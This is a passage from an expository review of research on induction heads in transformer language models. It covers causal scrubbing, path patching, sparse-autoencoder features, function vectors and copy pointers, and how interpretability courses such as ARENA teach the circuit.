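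Different routes run through the same components, so the experimenter first has to separate them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose version of path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, illustrate this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. Each occurrence can have its own label:

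output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four labels stand for the same text, the network's computation is unchanged. To test the claim that the second layer ignores the first layer's output, the experimenter assigns a different text to x₃ and the real text to the other three labels.

The Redwood researchers applied causal scrubbing to a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and that 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. The researchers measured the loss only on predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help there. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads processed a different, randomly chosen text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 increase that disappeared when the routes it named carried the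 real text again.

| Information that reaches the induction heads | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adding the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Running four first-layer heads in full | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
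| Idealising three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account recovered about a third of what the induction heads contribute. It did worst on the query, even though that part seems easiest because the current token's embedding is already in the residual stream at the second A.

Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current position. They write a fixed transformation of the current token there, so an induction head can get the token's identity from their output as well as from the embedding. A test that cuts off all first-layer heads therefore also removes this information.

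Other first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every earlier occurrence of the word. Each copy has the same vector in this model's first layer, so the result is the same as if the head had attended only to the current position. But the attention pattern varies from text to text, and substituting an average pattern damages the output. Exempting these heads and the previous-token head from the substitution brought the score to 91%. The researchers then treated the three heads that attend to copies as if they always attended to the current position, and dropped the exemption for the previous-token head. This is a more specific claim about the model, and it still scored 86%.

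Adding the last three tokens helps for a different reason. The heads can then match "X A B … X A" more strongly than "A B … A", which fits Adam Scherlis's earlier finding that two-token matches explain some of an induction head's effect.

Prefix matching and copying both passed this test, but the account of the inputs needed correcting. The induction heads use information from more than one position, and many first-layer heads have processed that information.

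### Path patching and a head that repeats words

The percentages above compare average losses, and averages can hide errors. If scrubbing raises the loss on one token by 0.5 and lowers it on another by 0.5, the average stays the same and the hypothesis looks perfect. In 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this by averaging the size of the change on each token:

proportion explained = 1 − mean |L_H − L| / mean |L₀ − L|

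L is the original model's loss on a token. L_H is the loss when the real text reaches the induction heads only through the routes in the hypothesis, and L₀ is the loss when none of it reaches them. A score of 100% would require L_H to equal L on every token.

Their model had the same design as the one in the scrubbing experiment, and the same three heads stood out. The test set was the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, which were not selected for places where induction helps. The simple routes for queries, keys and values each explained between about half and two thirds of the heads' effect when tested separately, but 28.2% when tested together.

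| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- |
| Embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 28.2% |
| The same positions, read through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Queries and keys that draw on the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Keys of head 1.5 that also include the attended token itself | 73.5% |

The three-token window was the shortest that performed well. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other heads, particularly 0.6, spread their attention over several recent tokens. An induction head that reads from these heads can match a longer stretch of text.

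The last addition came from looking at individual predictions. One text mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". By induction, the original model predicted "Folk" again after the second "Newport", and so did badly on "Jazz". Patching the paths outside the hypothesis made the model less capable of induction, so it did better on "Jazz" but worse on repeated words such as "Newport".

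Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 performs induction and also attends to earlier tokens in proportion to how likely they are to recur, regardless of the current token. They call the second behaviour parroting. A head can parrot only if its keys contain the identity of the attended token, which the two-head algorithm leaves out of the keys.

They checked the idea on two subsets of the data, using the hypothesis that had explained 55.2% overall. Their figures imply that it explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps, and about 46% where repeating some earlier token helps for whatever reason. (The paper gives two different baselines for its full dataset, 0.702 and 0.432, so these percentages are safer as a comparison with each other than with the table above.)

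The copying heads in one-layer models essentially do parroting. Head 1.5 does both parroting and induction, and it sums the two sets of attention scores before the softmax.

Even the last hypothesis left more than a quarter of the effect unexplained, and the researchers say the heads may do other things that nobody has characterised.

### Short and long prefixes in GPT-2 small

The two-head algorithm needs only one induction head, but GPT-2 small has five by a strict count and about two dozen by a looser one. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that some of these heads respond to different amounts of matching text, so redundancy may not explain all the extra heads.

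A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and hope that each has a single meaning. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small on z, the outputs of the layer's 12 heads placed end to end before the output matrix mixes them:

z ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

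Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any given token. In layer 5, about 20 features were active at a time. Because z has a separate block of 64 numbers for every head, each direction also divides into 12 blocks. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖,

where dᵢₖ is the block for that head and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

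Many of the features were specific cases of induction. In a small two-layer model, one feature became active at a token that "board" had followed earlier, such as "black" in a text that already contained "blackboard", and raised the logit of "board". The team found hundreds of such features, each for its own next token. They searched a million tokens and found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the "board" feature was inactive. In these places, induction often supported another next token more strongly than "board".

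They then inspected the ten features that belonged most strongly to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Ten features judged by eye are weak evidence about what any one head does. They can show that a head has several roles more reliably than they can show that it has only one, so the true share could be higher. A label such as "induction head" therefore describes one role of a head that probably has others.

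In layer 5, the features of heads 5.1 and 5.5 suggested that the two heads have different roles. Features of 5.1 tended to be active when at least two tokens matched, as in "A B C … A B", whereas one matching token was enough for features of 5.5. The researchers confirmed the difference without the autoencoders, on random sequences and on ordinary text. Head 5.1's attention to the right place rose sharply when the matching prefix grew from one token to two. When the researchers altered natural examples so that only the last token still matched, 5.1's induction score fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while 5.5's stayed above 0.4.

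The standard test on random tokens can't detect this difference, because it repeats a whole block. From the second token of the repeated block onwards, at least two tokens match, so both kinds of head score well.

This difference also affects relation swaps. In "Michael Jordan met Anna Smith. Michael", only the token "Michael" precedes the answer in both places, so patching should find a clear effect for head 5.5 and little for 5.1. Studying 5.1 would require two-token prefixes, as in "E A B … F C D … E A", and the predecessor swap would have to exchange "E A" and "F C" as units. The same difference may explain why the Mary-and-John circuit includes 5.5 but not 5.1. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the token before "John" is "and" the first time and a comma the second.

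Kissane and colleagues thus keep the match-and-copy algorithm but drop the idea that the many heads carrying it out in one model are interchangeable. GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, also showed signs of both kinds of head.

### Induction across the layers of larger models

Single heads are harder to isolate in models with billions of parameters. Instead of isolating heads, Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, multiplied the embedding at one position by 1 − ε, with ε around 0.05, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position and layer.

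The input was a block of 64 random tokens followed by a copy of the block. If a model performs induction, disturbing a token should affect the position where the model is about to predict that token again. In K M P Q K M P Q, for example, disturbing the first M should have the most effect at the second K, three positions later. For blocks of 64 tokens, the distance is 63 positions.

All three models Luick tested, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, had this peak at 63 by the last layer. In the early layers, the strongest response was usually 64 positions away, at the second copy of the disturbed token itself. In Gemma, the peak then moved to 63, mostly between layers 15 and 20 of 26. In GPT-2 XL, it moved more smoothly, between about layers 15 and 30 of 48. In Llama, it switched back and forth several times before settling at 63.

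This is what composition across layers should look like, since the model has to connect identical tokens before it can move one step along. But the change is spread over many layers. In Gemma, MLPs also contributed about as much to the final response as attention did, although the original account came from models without MLPs and gives them no role. The measure doesn't establish what the MLPs do, and they may only amplify a signal that attention heads have produced. Luick used random tokens throughout, so results on natural text could differ.

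### Few-shot tasks and function vectors

Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads might supply most in-context learning in large models, but they had not tested this by removing heads from a large model. Crosbie and Shutova partly addressed this in 2024 by ablating a small share of the induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, and on language tasks the ablated models gained little from the examples in the prompt. These results are direct evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in models much larger than GPT-2.

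This doesn't show that literal copying is the mechanism. In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the answer, "dirty", doesn't appear. A head that looks for earlier arrows and copies what followed them would predict "cold" or "small". To get the right answer, the model has to extract the relation between the words in each pair and apply it to a new word.

Some heads seem to carry information about that relation to the end of the prompt. Researchers select a few of these heads by activation patching and add up their outputs to get a function vector, which compactly represents the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream on another prompt can make the model perform the same task.

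*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) describes the selection step. The clean prompts contain intact pairs such as those above. In the counterfactual prompts, the pairs no longer share a relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". The experimenter patches each head's average output on the clean prompts into a counterfactual run. A head scores well if this makes "dirty", the opposite of "clean", more likely. The counterfactual resembles a relation swap, but it introduces new words and has no single wrong answer to compare with "dirty".

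Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated function-vector heads and induction heads separately and found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. They also found that many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. This makes the timing evidence from 2022 harder to interpret, because the appearance of induction heads during the phase change could coincide with better in-context learning even if few-shot accuracy depends mostly on the role some of them take on later.

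The overlap may also help reconcile this result with Crosbie and Shutova's. Some heads qualify for both groups, so removing the top induction heads may also remove function-vector heads. The choice of measure matters too, because the 2022 score came from ordinary text, where exact repetition is common. Induction can improve that score a great deal without helping a model find opposites.

Function vectors, too, depend on the format of the question as well as the relation. Opiełka and colleagues extracted them for seven relations, including opposites, categories and past tenses, using three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly at right angles to each other.

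In a steering experiment that illustrates the problem, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with "salty →". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet".

| Format the vector for opposites came from | Function vector mainly raises | Effect of concept vector on "sweet" |
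| --- | --- | --- |
| English, open questions | "sweet", by 56 points | +49 points |
| French, open questions | The beginnings of French words, by 31 and 27 points | +54 points |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket, by 53 points | +35 points |

Opiełka and colleagues derived the concept vectors from a different set of heads, those whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts expressed the same relation, whatever the format. The top five heads by this criterion did not overlap with the top five by patching in any of the four models. The two rankings did overlap further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads.

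Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, so the heads that drive few-shot answers seem to combine information about the relation with information about the answer's format. The 2021 circuit uses neither kind of information, though the later account still relies on attention heads to bring information from the examples to the final token.

### Copying tokens and copying words

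A model can also reproduce earlier text without copying it piece by piece. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares the two methods to how a person might copy out a sentence, either letter by letter or by recognising a familiar word such as "windowpane" and writing it from memory.

In this account, token induction heads follow the first route, like the heads Olsson and colleagues described. Concept induction heads follow the second and carry the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens. When the researchers disabled token induction heads, models tended to paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

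A test on random tokens favours the exact-copying route, because such a sequence contains few words for a concept head to recognise. The translation head in the 2022 study may have been an early example of a concept head, since its copying score would be low if it passed on a meaning and later layers chose the token. Olsson and colleagues had treated such heads as a looser form of the same algorithm. The dual-route model proposes two parallel mechanisms, which would explain why damage to exact copying can leave the meaning intact.

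### Inexact matching as induction over features

In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic examined inexact matching in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's commercial models. HeadVis is also the name of their tool for inspecting attention heads on ordinary text.

One head seemed to perform induction on rhymes. In a poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break that had followed "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. To find out why, the team expressed the vectors at both places as sums of features, from a dictionary of 10 million. If the query side is Σ_f a_f d_f and the key side is Σ_g b_g d_g, then the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

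score ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (d_fᵀ W_QK d_g)

In a literal induction head, the largest term pairs "the current token is X" with "the token before this was X". In the rhyme head, the largest term instead paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit did the same thing as in a literal induction head, raising the logit of the token it received, which here was a line break.

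Luger and colleagues describe fuzzy induction as ordinary induction with features in place of tokens. Some heads matched words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Literal copying was more common among induction heads in early layers, while fuzzier matching was more common in middle layers. The usual induction score misses much of this fuzzier matching because it counts only attention to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

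This keeps the division between a QK circuit that matches and an OV circuit that copies, and attributes all the inexactness to the QK circuit. That may not hold for every fuzzy head. The rhyme head has nothing to translate, because a line break is the same after any rhyme, but the 2022 translation head had a low copying score.

Explanations from single examples can also mislead. Another head in Haiku attends from the second part of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". Its features suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the team tested each year separately in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

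K-composition also occurred between two heads that, unlike those in the induction circuit, used neither the previous token nor copying. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the later head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a" position. The later head used those features in its key, and seems to respond when one place doesn't belong with another. When the team changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

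### Induction heads as smoothed counting

The toy induction head gives equal weight to all earlier copies of the current token, which amounts to counting what followed it. Counting works poorly when matches are rare. If a pair of tokens has occurred once and C followed, a pure counter gives C a probability of 100% and every other token zero. Designers of older language models smoothed their counts to deal with this. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an induction circuit can smooth its counts in the same way.

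They consider Markov chains of order k, random processes in which the last k tokens determine the probabilities of the next one. Their circuit has k heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens one, two and up to k places back, and one head in the second layer. That head compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before every earlier position s, and counts the number of agreements, n_s. With equal weight β on each agreement, the predicted probability of token m is

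P(m) = ( e^κ / V + Σ_s e^(β n_s) [x_s = m] ) / ( e^κ + Σ_s e^(β n_s) ).

The square bracket is 1 if the token at position s is m and 0 otherwise, and V is the vocabulary size. The terms with κ come from attention to a start token and disappear if there isn't one.

Suppose the vocabulary is A to E, there is no start token, and the text ends in "A B". Earlier in the text, "A B" occurred once and was followed by C. B also followed a token other than A four times, and D came next each time. There are five other positions where the token two back is not A and the token one back is not B. Each of the five tokens in the vocabulary occurs at one of these positions.

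| Weight β | Weight of the exact match | Total weight of the four partial matches | P(C) | P(D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 403.4 | 80.3 | 83% | 17% |

A large β makes the head give the most weight to the single exact match, and as β grows without limit the head becomes a pure counter. A small β lets frequent partial matches outweigh the exact one. Which is better depends on the text. If B has much the same effect whatever comes before it, the four cases with D are useful evidence, which favors a small β. When no exact match exists, the head relies on partial matches even if β stays the same.

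The start token provides a second kind of smoothing. In the construction, its vector is an even mixture of all tokens, so attention to it adds the same amount to each token's count. If the head otherwise uses only exact matches, the right value of κ adds 1 to every count. In the example, C then gets (1 + 1) / (1 + 5) ≈ 33%, and each other token gets about 17%. Elhage and colleagues had seen induction heads attend to the start token when nothing matched and regarded this as a resting state. In this construction, the same attention makes the predicted probabilities less extreme even when there is a match.

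The formula also gives one way a head could specialise in long prefixes. With β = 5, κ = 7 and no other candidates, a position with one agreement gets about 12% of the attention and the start token gets 88%. A position with two agreements gets 95%. This resembles the behaviour of head 5.1 in GPT-2 small, though D'Angelo and colleagues did not study that model.

They trained small models on chains of order 2 with five tokens, including a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP. The models developed the predicted circuit, in which one first-layer head copied the previous token and another copied the token before that. In one version of the task, the rules for different pairs of tokens were unrelated, and the best possible strategy was to add a constant to every count. Models with a start token came close to it. In another version, where pairs that shared their second token had similar rules,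 the models spread attention over partial matches, gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token, and did better than any method that added a fixed constant.

The result fits the path-patching finding that a window of several tokens predicts an induction head's behaviour better than the current token alone. The result also keeps both layers and both steps of the original circuit, but makes exact matching the extreme case of a graded comparison. It is an open question whether GPT-2's heads follow this formula. The formula counts only exact agreement at each position, but some tokens in a natural vocabulary have similar meanings.

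### A separate pointer for copying

The experiments so far tested transformers that learn to copy using their usual components. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component just for copying and looked at what happened to the induction heads.

About 60% of the tokens in one common training set have already appeared in the preceding 4,000 tokens, so copying is often useful. A standard model must produce every copied token through the unembedding matrix, which assigns a score to the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi's extra component points at an earlier position instead. It compares a query from the current final vector with keys from the final vectors at earlier positions, and turns the scores into weights α(τ) over positions τ. The probability that it gives a token is the total weight on that token's earlier occurrences:

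p_copy(v) = Σ α(τ), over all τ where the token is v

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocabulary(v) + λ p_copy(v)

The model learns when to copy by adjusting λ at each token. Suppose the pointer puts weights of 0.7 and 0.2 on two earlier occurrences of B, the usual output gives B a probability of 0.05, and λ is 0.8. B's final probability is then 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the pointer. They tested the largest ones on random tokens repeated once, and counted attention heads with an induction score above 0.3 as induction heads. With a total length of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the models with the pointer had 4, but the models with the pointer copied better. Those that could attend to distant text in at least some layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048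 tokens, an ordinary model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability.

The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies. But some of the induction has moved to the pointer, which has its own queries and keys. The final vector at B can include information about the A before it. A pointer that attends from the later A to B and raises the probability of B does the same job as an induction head, but its copying step needs no training. Godey and Artzi count only heads in the original layers, so their totals exclude the pointer.

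They attribute the improvement to how errors are corrected during training. Corrections normally pass back through the unembedding matrix, which compresses a signal with one number per vocabulary token into a much shorter vector. In a 135-million-parameter model, this step removed more than 99% of the signal's size. The pointer's corrections pass through a table with one row per earlier position, and up to 85% of their size survived near the start of a text. Blocking these corrections from reaching the rest of the network removed most of the benefit. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, gained nothing from the pointer.

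In one artificial task, each sequence repeats a single symbol, so the answer is always the current token and the model does not need to search for an earlier match. With 512,000 possible symbols, an ordinary 135-million-parameter model reached only 34% accuracy, while the version with the pointer solved the task. Copying, supposedly the easy half of induction, can therefore be hard to learn when the vocabulary is large.

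## How the induction circuit became a standard lesson

Courses still introduce interpretability with the two-head circuit, mostly in its simple 2021 form. The oldest teaching material is a set of exercises, published on the Transformer Circuits website to accompany the framework paper by Elhage and colleagues. Readers write out the weights of attention heads by hand, including an induction head. The researchers had found this useful for checking that they understood the mechanism down to individual parameters. A Stanford CS25 lecture, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, also covers the circuit, as does Nanda's video *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which is aimed at viewers who haven't read the 2022 paper.

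### Courses and their order

In the interpretability topic of Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum, a self-study course, students can either train a small network to recognise handwritten digits and work out how it does so, or find the induction heads in GPT-2.

ARENA, a technical AI safety training programme, publishes programming notebooks that several other courses build on. Students first code a transformer, then look for induction heads in notebook 1.2, and reach the Mary-and-John circuit in notebook 1.4.1. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has a unit based on the same material. BlueDot's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* lists induction heads among its main resources and indirect object identification (the usual name for the Mary-and-John task) among the optional ones.

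The circuit can also be taught last. *Induction Heads* (Tsugrii, 2025), part of an online book, presents it after the chapters on attribution, patching and ablation, as a case study that combines these methods. The survey by Barez and colleagues has three case studies of induction heads, under feature extraction, circuits and learning dynamics.

### From a falling loss to a patched activation

*Introduction to mechanistic interpretability* and *Opening the box*, two versions of arena-in-12-weeks' companion course to ARENA, describe the exercise in detail. The student first generates a block of random tokens, repeats it and plots the model's loss at each position. The loss falls sharply in the second copy, which shows that the model uses its prompt but not how.

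Next, the student computes an induction score for each of the 24 heads in a two-layer attention-only model. For a repeated block of N tokens, the score measures attention N − 1 positions back. A student who looks N positions back by mistake will find duplicate-token heads instead. With the correct offset, heads 1.4 and 1.10 usually score high. The student then tests new random blocks, and then a sequence whose second half doesn't repeat the first, where the score should drop. On ordinary prose, head 1.4 can look like a head that attends to the first token, so the label "induction head" describes only what it does on repeated text.

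Like the models in the 2021 study, this one keeps positions out of the residual stream, which rules out pointer arithmetic.

Next, the student does attribution, multiplying each head's output by the unembedding vector of the correct next token to test whether the head pushes the model towards the right answer. The circuit needs head 0.7, the model's most prominent previous-token head, but this head should score low because it affects the answer through the keys of later heads. *See the circuit, then prove it*, another guide to the notebook, warns that a weak attribution score doesn't make a head unimportant.

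Ablation can show that a head matters even when its attribution is low. The student measures the loss on the second copy under three conditions: with the model intact, with the candidate head's output set to zero, and with the output of a head that has a low induction score set to zero instead. The third loss gives a rough baseline for the effect of removing any head. Ablating head 0.7 should raise the loss despite its low attribution. Students who want to go further can then multiply out the QK and OV circuits to check whether the weights support the same explanation.

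arena-in-12-weeks leaves patching to a later lesson on other prompts. A tutorial by StefanHex, written during a research training programme in the winter of 2022, applies it directly to induction. The prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", and the answer is "Hart". StefanHex patches the residual stream of GPT-2 small with values from three altered prompts. The first has a different surname, the second has a different first name where "Alex" first occurs, and the third has a different first name at the end.

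In the second case, information about the first name moved to the surname's position in layer 4 and on to the final token around layers 5 and 6. This matches the locations of previous-token head 4.11 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. The surname reached the final token mostly around layer 10, which is later than expected from the locations of those heads. In the Mary-and-John circuit, induction heads help heads in layers 9 and 10 find the right name. Something similar may happen here, but a single prompt can't establish that.

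Changing the final "Alex" gave a trivial result because information can't move from the last token to earlier ones, so patching that token at any layer just reproduced the altered run. Changing the first "Alex" left the model with no way to work out the surname, so the patches weakened "Hart" without favouring any other answer. A predecessor swap between two full names would have supplied a definite wrong answer.

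The results were clearer in a two-layer model with MLPs. There, information about the first name reached the surname's position in layer 0, and the surname reached the final token in layer 1. Patching single heads suggested that head 0.2 was the previous-token head and head 1.6 the main induction head. StefanHex also suspected a second route through duplicate-token head 0.1 but hadn't tested it.

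StefanHex looks at attention patterns only after patching, whereas ARENA's students start with them. An induction score is useful only to someone who already knows what an induction head looks like, so patching first is better for studying a behaviour nobody has explained.

### Which prompts students patch

Few of the other courses use induction to teach patching. One exception is *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai software library, in which readers patch the model's attention weights. Tsvilodub's university course sheet, *Mechanistic interpretability*, and arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models* both use Mary-and-John sentences. Grässel's slides for a Heidelberg seminar, *Activation Patching in GPT-2*, explain patching through causal tracing of facts. The patching prompts in the *Exercises* chapter of Tsugrii's book are about the Colosseum and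 the Louvre.

| Material | Prompts for patching | Place of induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StefanHex | Induction, with a repeated name | Same tutorial |
| Penzai | Induction, with repeated digits | Same tutorial |
| arena-in-12-weeks | Mary and John | Earlier lesson, with scores and ablation |
| TransformerLens | Mary and John | Separate notebook that detects types of head |
| Tsvilodub | Mary and John | Absent from the sheet |
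| Tsugrii | Landmarks | Later case study |
| Grässel | Facts | Absent from the slides |

University courses on circuits also favour the Mary-and-John task. Northeastern's *Circuits* uses it as the main example after earlier lessons on patching. A course chapter by Demidov and Goswami covers induction heads, but its demonstration relies on attention patterns.

Shared code probably explains some of this preference. The eight practice sentences in arena-in-12-weeks match those in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. Tsvilodub took the code for the patching exercise from a demonstration notebook, and the sheet's logit differences of 4.276 and −2.738 match those in TransformerLens' patching notebook. The three Mary-and-John entries in the table therefore don't represent independent decisions about how best to teach patching.

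### Why the circuit suits beginners

A beginner who gets a strange result has to work out whether the model or the code caused it. This is easier with induction because the expected result is known in advance. If the top-scoring head in the two-layer model doesn't attend to the right positions on a new random block, the code is the first thing to check. Huang found a program that altered part of every head instead of one whole head, which suggests that experienced researchers need such checks too.

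Students can also generate as many random sequences as they like to test whether a result depends on particular words. Relation swaps add exact counterfactuals with the same tokens and a known wrong answer. Students can then predict which layer and position a patch should work at before running it, and learn from the prediction even if it is wrong.

The hardware requirements are modest. arena-in-12-weeks runs the two-layer model on an ordinary processor, and StefanHex's tutorial works with a free account on Colab, Google's service for running notebooks online. The Penzai tutorial for the 7-billion-parameter model needs an accelerator with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. However, a version for a smaller Gemma model should run on one of Colab's basic graphics processors.

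These features fit Neel Nanda's advice to newcomers in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends spending at most a month on the basics and then learning by doing research, starting with projects of one to five days. He warns against reading papers for months before writing any code. One learner, who described completing Hilton's exercise in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, needed around eight hours, most of them on ARENA's material.

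### What beginners may wrongly conclude

In arena-in-12-weeks, the required part of ARENA's notebook ends with the induction scores, and attribution, ablation and weight analysis are optional. A student can therefore finish the assignment with a list of "induction heads" but no evidence that any of them affects a prediction. arena-in-12-weeks explains that a high score shows only where a head attends, but students may remember the striking diagonal stripe in the attention pattern better than the warning. Requiring the ablation would be a simple improvement.

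The clean result can also raise false expectations. *Opening the box* introduces the puzzle with GPT-2 and promises that students can find "the two specific attention heads responsible". This is a reasonable simplification for the two-layer model. In GPT-2 small, however, removing five induction heads left more than a third of the benefit from repeated text, so no pair of heads can be responsible for all of it. A later part of the notebook has students repeat the search in GPT-2 small, so they should learn this early.

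Random tokens cause a different problem. The Penzai tutorial avoids them because Gemma, trained on natural text, tends to get confused by tokens drawn uniformly from its vocabulary. It uses a string of 20 random digits instead:

01976954310149754605

When the string is repeated, the model gives the correct digit a probability of around 5% to 10% in the first copy. In the second copy, the probability rises to about 80% to 100% after four digits.

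Digits are more familiar to the model, but there are only ten of them, so a match on one digit is often ambiguous. In this string, 1 occurs three times, followed by 9, 0 and 4. Even "01" occurs twice, followed first by 9 and then by 4. The next digit becomes certain only after "019". This ambiguity may explain why the model needs several digits to recover the pattern. It also makes the exercise a less direct test of the two-head algorithm, which matches a single token.

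A more general objection is that researchers now spend much of their time on other methods. Nanda's list of essential techniques includes activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and studying the texts that most strongly activate a component. Students practise none of these in the required part of the induction exercise, though they do learn to record and inspect a model's internal values. Nanda considers direct logit attribution useful but optional. He recommends coding the essential techniques on a simple model such as GPT-2 small, and in September 2025 he suggested the larger Qwen3 models as a good default.

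Nanda also defines the field more broadly than reverse engineering circuits. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. He studies models to make powerful AI systems safer, and a probe, a classifier that detects a useful signal inside a model, can help with that even if nobody knows how the model computes the signal.

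This is a good argument against spending weeks on induction heads, but a weaker one against spending a day. Students can also return to the same circuit in later lessons with newer tools. Kissane and colleagues found induction features with sparse autoencoders, and Luger and colleagues used features to explain a head that performs induction on rhymes. Students who know the literal version of induction can compare these results with it.

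Individual learners' accounts are limited evidence of what the lesson teaches. Demidov, writing as a student, found the 2022 paper easy and engaging but struggled most with how the induction head works. Demidov and Goswami's chapter confuses the roles of the two heads and repeats the 2022 paper's reversed definition of prefix matching. A student who looked for the reversed pattern in a real model would soon notice the mistake, but someone who only read the chapter might not. None of these accounts measures what students can do afterwards. A useful test would be to start groups on different exercises and then have them all analyse an unfamiliar behaviour.

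### Names and facts as alternatives

The Mary-and-John task has the advantage of using natural sentences, and it clearly shows why attribution isn't enough. On the practice sentences, the accumulated output at the last token barely favours the right name until layer 7. Attention in layer 9 adds most of the preference, and layers 10 and 11 then reduce it. The earlier heads that direct the name movers hardly appear in a plot of these contributions, but patching can detect them.

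arena-in-12-weeks has students produce one patching map by layer and position, test individual heads, and give a reason why their result might not hold more generally. Path patching is optional in this lesson and in another version of the same course.

Natural names bring complications that random tokens avoid. The logit difference across TransformerLens' eight sentences averages 3.55 but ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. It is 2.60 when Amy gives a drink to Martin and 5.77 when Martin gives it to Amy. GPT-2's final layer normalisation alone raises "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". Testing each sentence with both answers controls for such preferences on average. Because the circuit has backup heads, a beginner also has to deal with redundancy before seeing a simple case.

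Facts are closer to what people usually want to know about a language model, and causal tracing introduces MLPs, which the two-head circuit leaves out. But the results depend on the type of corruption and the metric, and there is no agreed algorithm to compare them with. Grässel also notes in the Heidelberg slides that "The Eiffel" could continue as "The Eiffel affair", so the model may need the whole name before it can retrieve a fact.

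Induction therefore seems the best of the three tasks for learning whether one's tools work, provided students go as far as patching. The Mary-and-John task makes a good second exercise because it adds natural text and redundancy but still has a published circuit for comparison. Factual recall suits students who can already judge how much a result depends on the method.

### A test case for automated searches

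The known circuit is useful for checking software as well as students' code. Conmy and colleagues (2023) included induction in a small attention-only transformer among the tasks for ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output through the connections between components. It replaces the information on each connection with its value from a counterfactual prompt and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

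A researcher can tell that a search has gone wrong if it misses the previous-token head, but it is harder to say what the complete answer should be. The scrubbing experiments showed that several other first-layer heads carry information to the induction heads, so a search that includes them may be more accurate than one that returns only two heads.

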